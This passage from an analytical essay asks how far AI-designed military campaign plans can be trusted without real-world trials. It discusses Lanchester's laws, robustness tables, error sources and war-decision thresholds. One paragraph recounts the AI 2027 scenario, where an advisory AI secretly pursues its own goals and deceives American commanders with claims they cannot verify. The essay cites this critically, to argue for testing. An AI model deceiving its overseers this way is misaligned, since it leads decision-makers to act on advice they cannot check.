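This argument is convincing for a campaign as a whole, but less so for its parts. A single campaign may include hundreds of missile launches and thousands of truck journeys, which provide plenty of evidence about missiles and trucks, but it provides only one observation of whether the invader gives up.

### The case that better AI needs less feedback

AI 2027, a scenario written by a group of AI forecasters, describes a much more capable AI. By mid-2028 it can give extremely compelling advice from "a very small amount of information". It promises the US military that within a few months it can provide weapons that can resist anything China might build. Robots build factories that produce more robots, and this economy would double in about a year even without trading with the human economy. AI 2027 basically agrees on this point with the "Industrial Explosion" section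 of a report by Forethought, a research organisation. According to a summary of its lessons, AI 2027 also claims that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage.

If such systems arrived, four arguments for needing fewer real trials would become stronger. A better system could learn more from each trial, make better use of old data, and design concepts that work under many assumptions, so no single assumption would need to be exact. And a country with far more and better weapons could win even with a flawed plan.

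There is good evidence that a system can learn a lot from a short trial if the trial produces many measurements. The racing drone Swift needed only about 50 seconds of real flight data to correct its simulator. But a result recorded only as a win or a loss carries at most one bit of information, however intelligent the analyst. Even a more capable system would therefore have to learn from what happened during the trial, such as when each convoy arrived or which orders failed to reach their recipients. This would greatly improve the models of convoys and orders, but it would improve the model of an enemy less if that enemy was holding something back.

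Old data may hold some easy gains. The tests of the Lanchester equations, for example, covered only a few battles. An AI that could read thousands of scanned war diaries, reconcile the two sides' accounts and estimate the missing figures might extend those tests to many more. It would have to avoid the mistake in the sepsis tool, and the records still would not show how an enemy would respond to a concept that nobody had tried.

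A robust concept can reduce the need for information about the enemy. Imagine two concepts for the island's defence:

| Concept | Invader has fuel for two weeks | Invader has fuel for a month | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only the supply ships | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Attack ships, ports and landed troops | 62% | 58% | 60% |

If the two cases are equally likely, the defenders should choose the mixed attack, even without knowing how much fuel the invader has. If they could find out and choose accordingly, they would win 69% of the time on average. Robustness therefore makes the missing information less important, though it would still help. Robustness also protects only against the possibilities in the table. An invader who can lay a fuel pipeline, for example, might beat both concepts.

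A material advantage can also make up for planning errors, but it may have to be very large. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a preliminary assessment for the research organisation RAND, recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI in operational concepts that rely on mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, which means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how.

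ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports an example from RAND's analysis in which 300 superior aircraft, each able to kill nine enemy aircraft for every one lost, face 950 cheaper drones. In a First World War-era mathematical model, the drones win every time. The example is meant to compare numbers with quality, not to validate plans, but it can also show how much error a material advantage allows for.

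The result is consistent with Lanchester's square law, which puts the drones' strength at 950², or 902,500, and the aircraft's at 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones win, but they would lose if each aircraft were 11 times as good as a drone instead of nine. Under the linear law, 300 aircraft that are nine times as good equal 2,700 drones and would easily beat 950. Neither law fits historical battles well, and the linear law fitted Dinges's Kursk data better. A side with 3,000 drones would win under either law, but a side with 950 would need to know a good deal about real air combat before trusting this result.

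The best version of the argument in AI 2027 is that if one country could outproduce its rival many times over, it would not need an accurate campaign model to win most battles. But a large industrial advantage does not guarantee political success, as the United States found in Iraq after 2003. A rival that sees the advantage coming may also attack early, hide its forces or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

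AI 2027 also gives a reason not to accept persuasive advice in place of testing. In its plot, the AI giving the persuasive advice is secretly pursuing its own goals. It convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The commanders cannot check this independently. The two arsenals never fight each other, so nobody in the story learns whether the weapons would have worked. Drug approvals in the scenario are faster than ever before but still "excruciatingly slow". AI 2027 describes its account of this stage as guesswork, so the story is better evidence of what its writers consider plausible than of what AI will be able to do.

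### What computing, measurement and the enemy can each settle

These disagreements become easier to judge after dividing a simulator's errors by what could remove them:

| What can remove the error | Examples from the island's defence |
|---|---|
| More computing | Too few simulated runs, too few concepts tried, a simulated invader who misses moves that the simulator allows |
| Peacetime measurement | Missile accuracy, truck speeds on wet roads, how fast tired crews reload, how well staffs work without radio |
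| The enemy's response | Weapons the invader has kept secret, changes he makes after losing his first ships, how long he fights on without fuel |

Better AI would help in all three rows. In the first, it can do the work alone. In the second, it can choose the most informative tests and analyse the results well, but people still have to drive the trucks and fire the missiles. In the third, it can suggest more possible responses and estimate their likelihood. Intelligence services may discover some secret weapons in peacetime, so the boundary between the last two rows is not fixed.

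The size of each error matters as much as its type. Suppose, for illustration, that the staff's estimate of its chance of winning has a standard error of 3 percentage points from too little computing, 8 from poor measurement and 12 from the enemy's unknown response. If these errors are independent, the total is √(3² + 8² + 12²), or 14.7 points. Unlimited computing would reduce the total to 14.4, and adding perfect peacetime measurement would reduce it to 12. Nobody has measured the real sizes of these errors for any campaign model. Measurement error could be the largest if the enemy is predictable and the equipment is new.

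### Validation or better odds

A state that has already been invaded can't wait for 194 trials. If its best estimate gives one concept a 55% chance of success and another 50%, it should normally choose the first. The 5% standard at the start of this section is for deciding when to claim a difference, so the state doesn't have to meet it before choosing.

Uncertainty about the 55% is not a reason to reject the concept either. If winning is all that counts, a concept that is equally likely to have a 30% or an 80% chance of winning a single war is as good as one known to have a 55% chance. But a search produces estimates that are too high on average, which would mislead the state, so the state should lower the score of an AI-designed concept before comparing it with a familiar one.

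A state has more time when it is deciding which weapons to buy or how to train. It can run some trials, and a mistake may last for decades. Better odds than a rival's are still a sensible goal, but testing is one of the cheapest ways to get them, even though the rival may be watching.

Starting a war requires a higher standard, because the state could also choose peace. If losing would cost three times as much as winning would gain, war is worth the risk only if

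p > 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

where p is the chance of winning. A concept that scores 80% in simulation passes this test. If the search has inflated the score by 11 points, as in the earlier example with 1,000 candidates, the real chance is 69% and the state should not attack. Having a better plan than its rival would not change that.

The rival may have run a similar search. If each side really has a 50% chance of winning and both searches inflate their scores by 11 points, each government will estimate its own chance at 61%. These estimates can't both be right, because they add up to more than 100%. Either government could discover the problem without fighting by using its own simulator to search for the enemy's best concept too. If that concept also wins 61% of the time, at least one score is too high.
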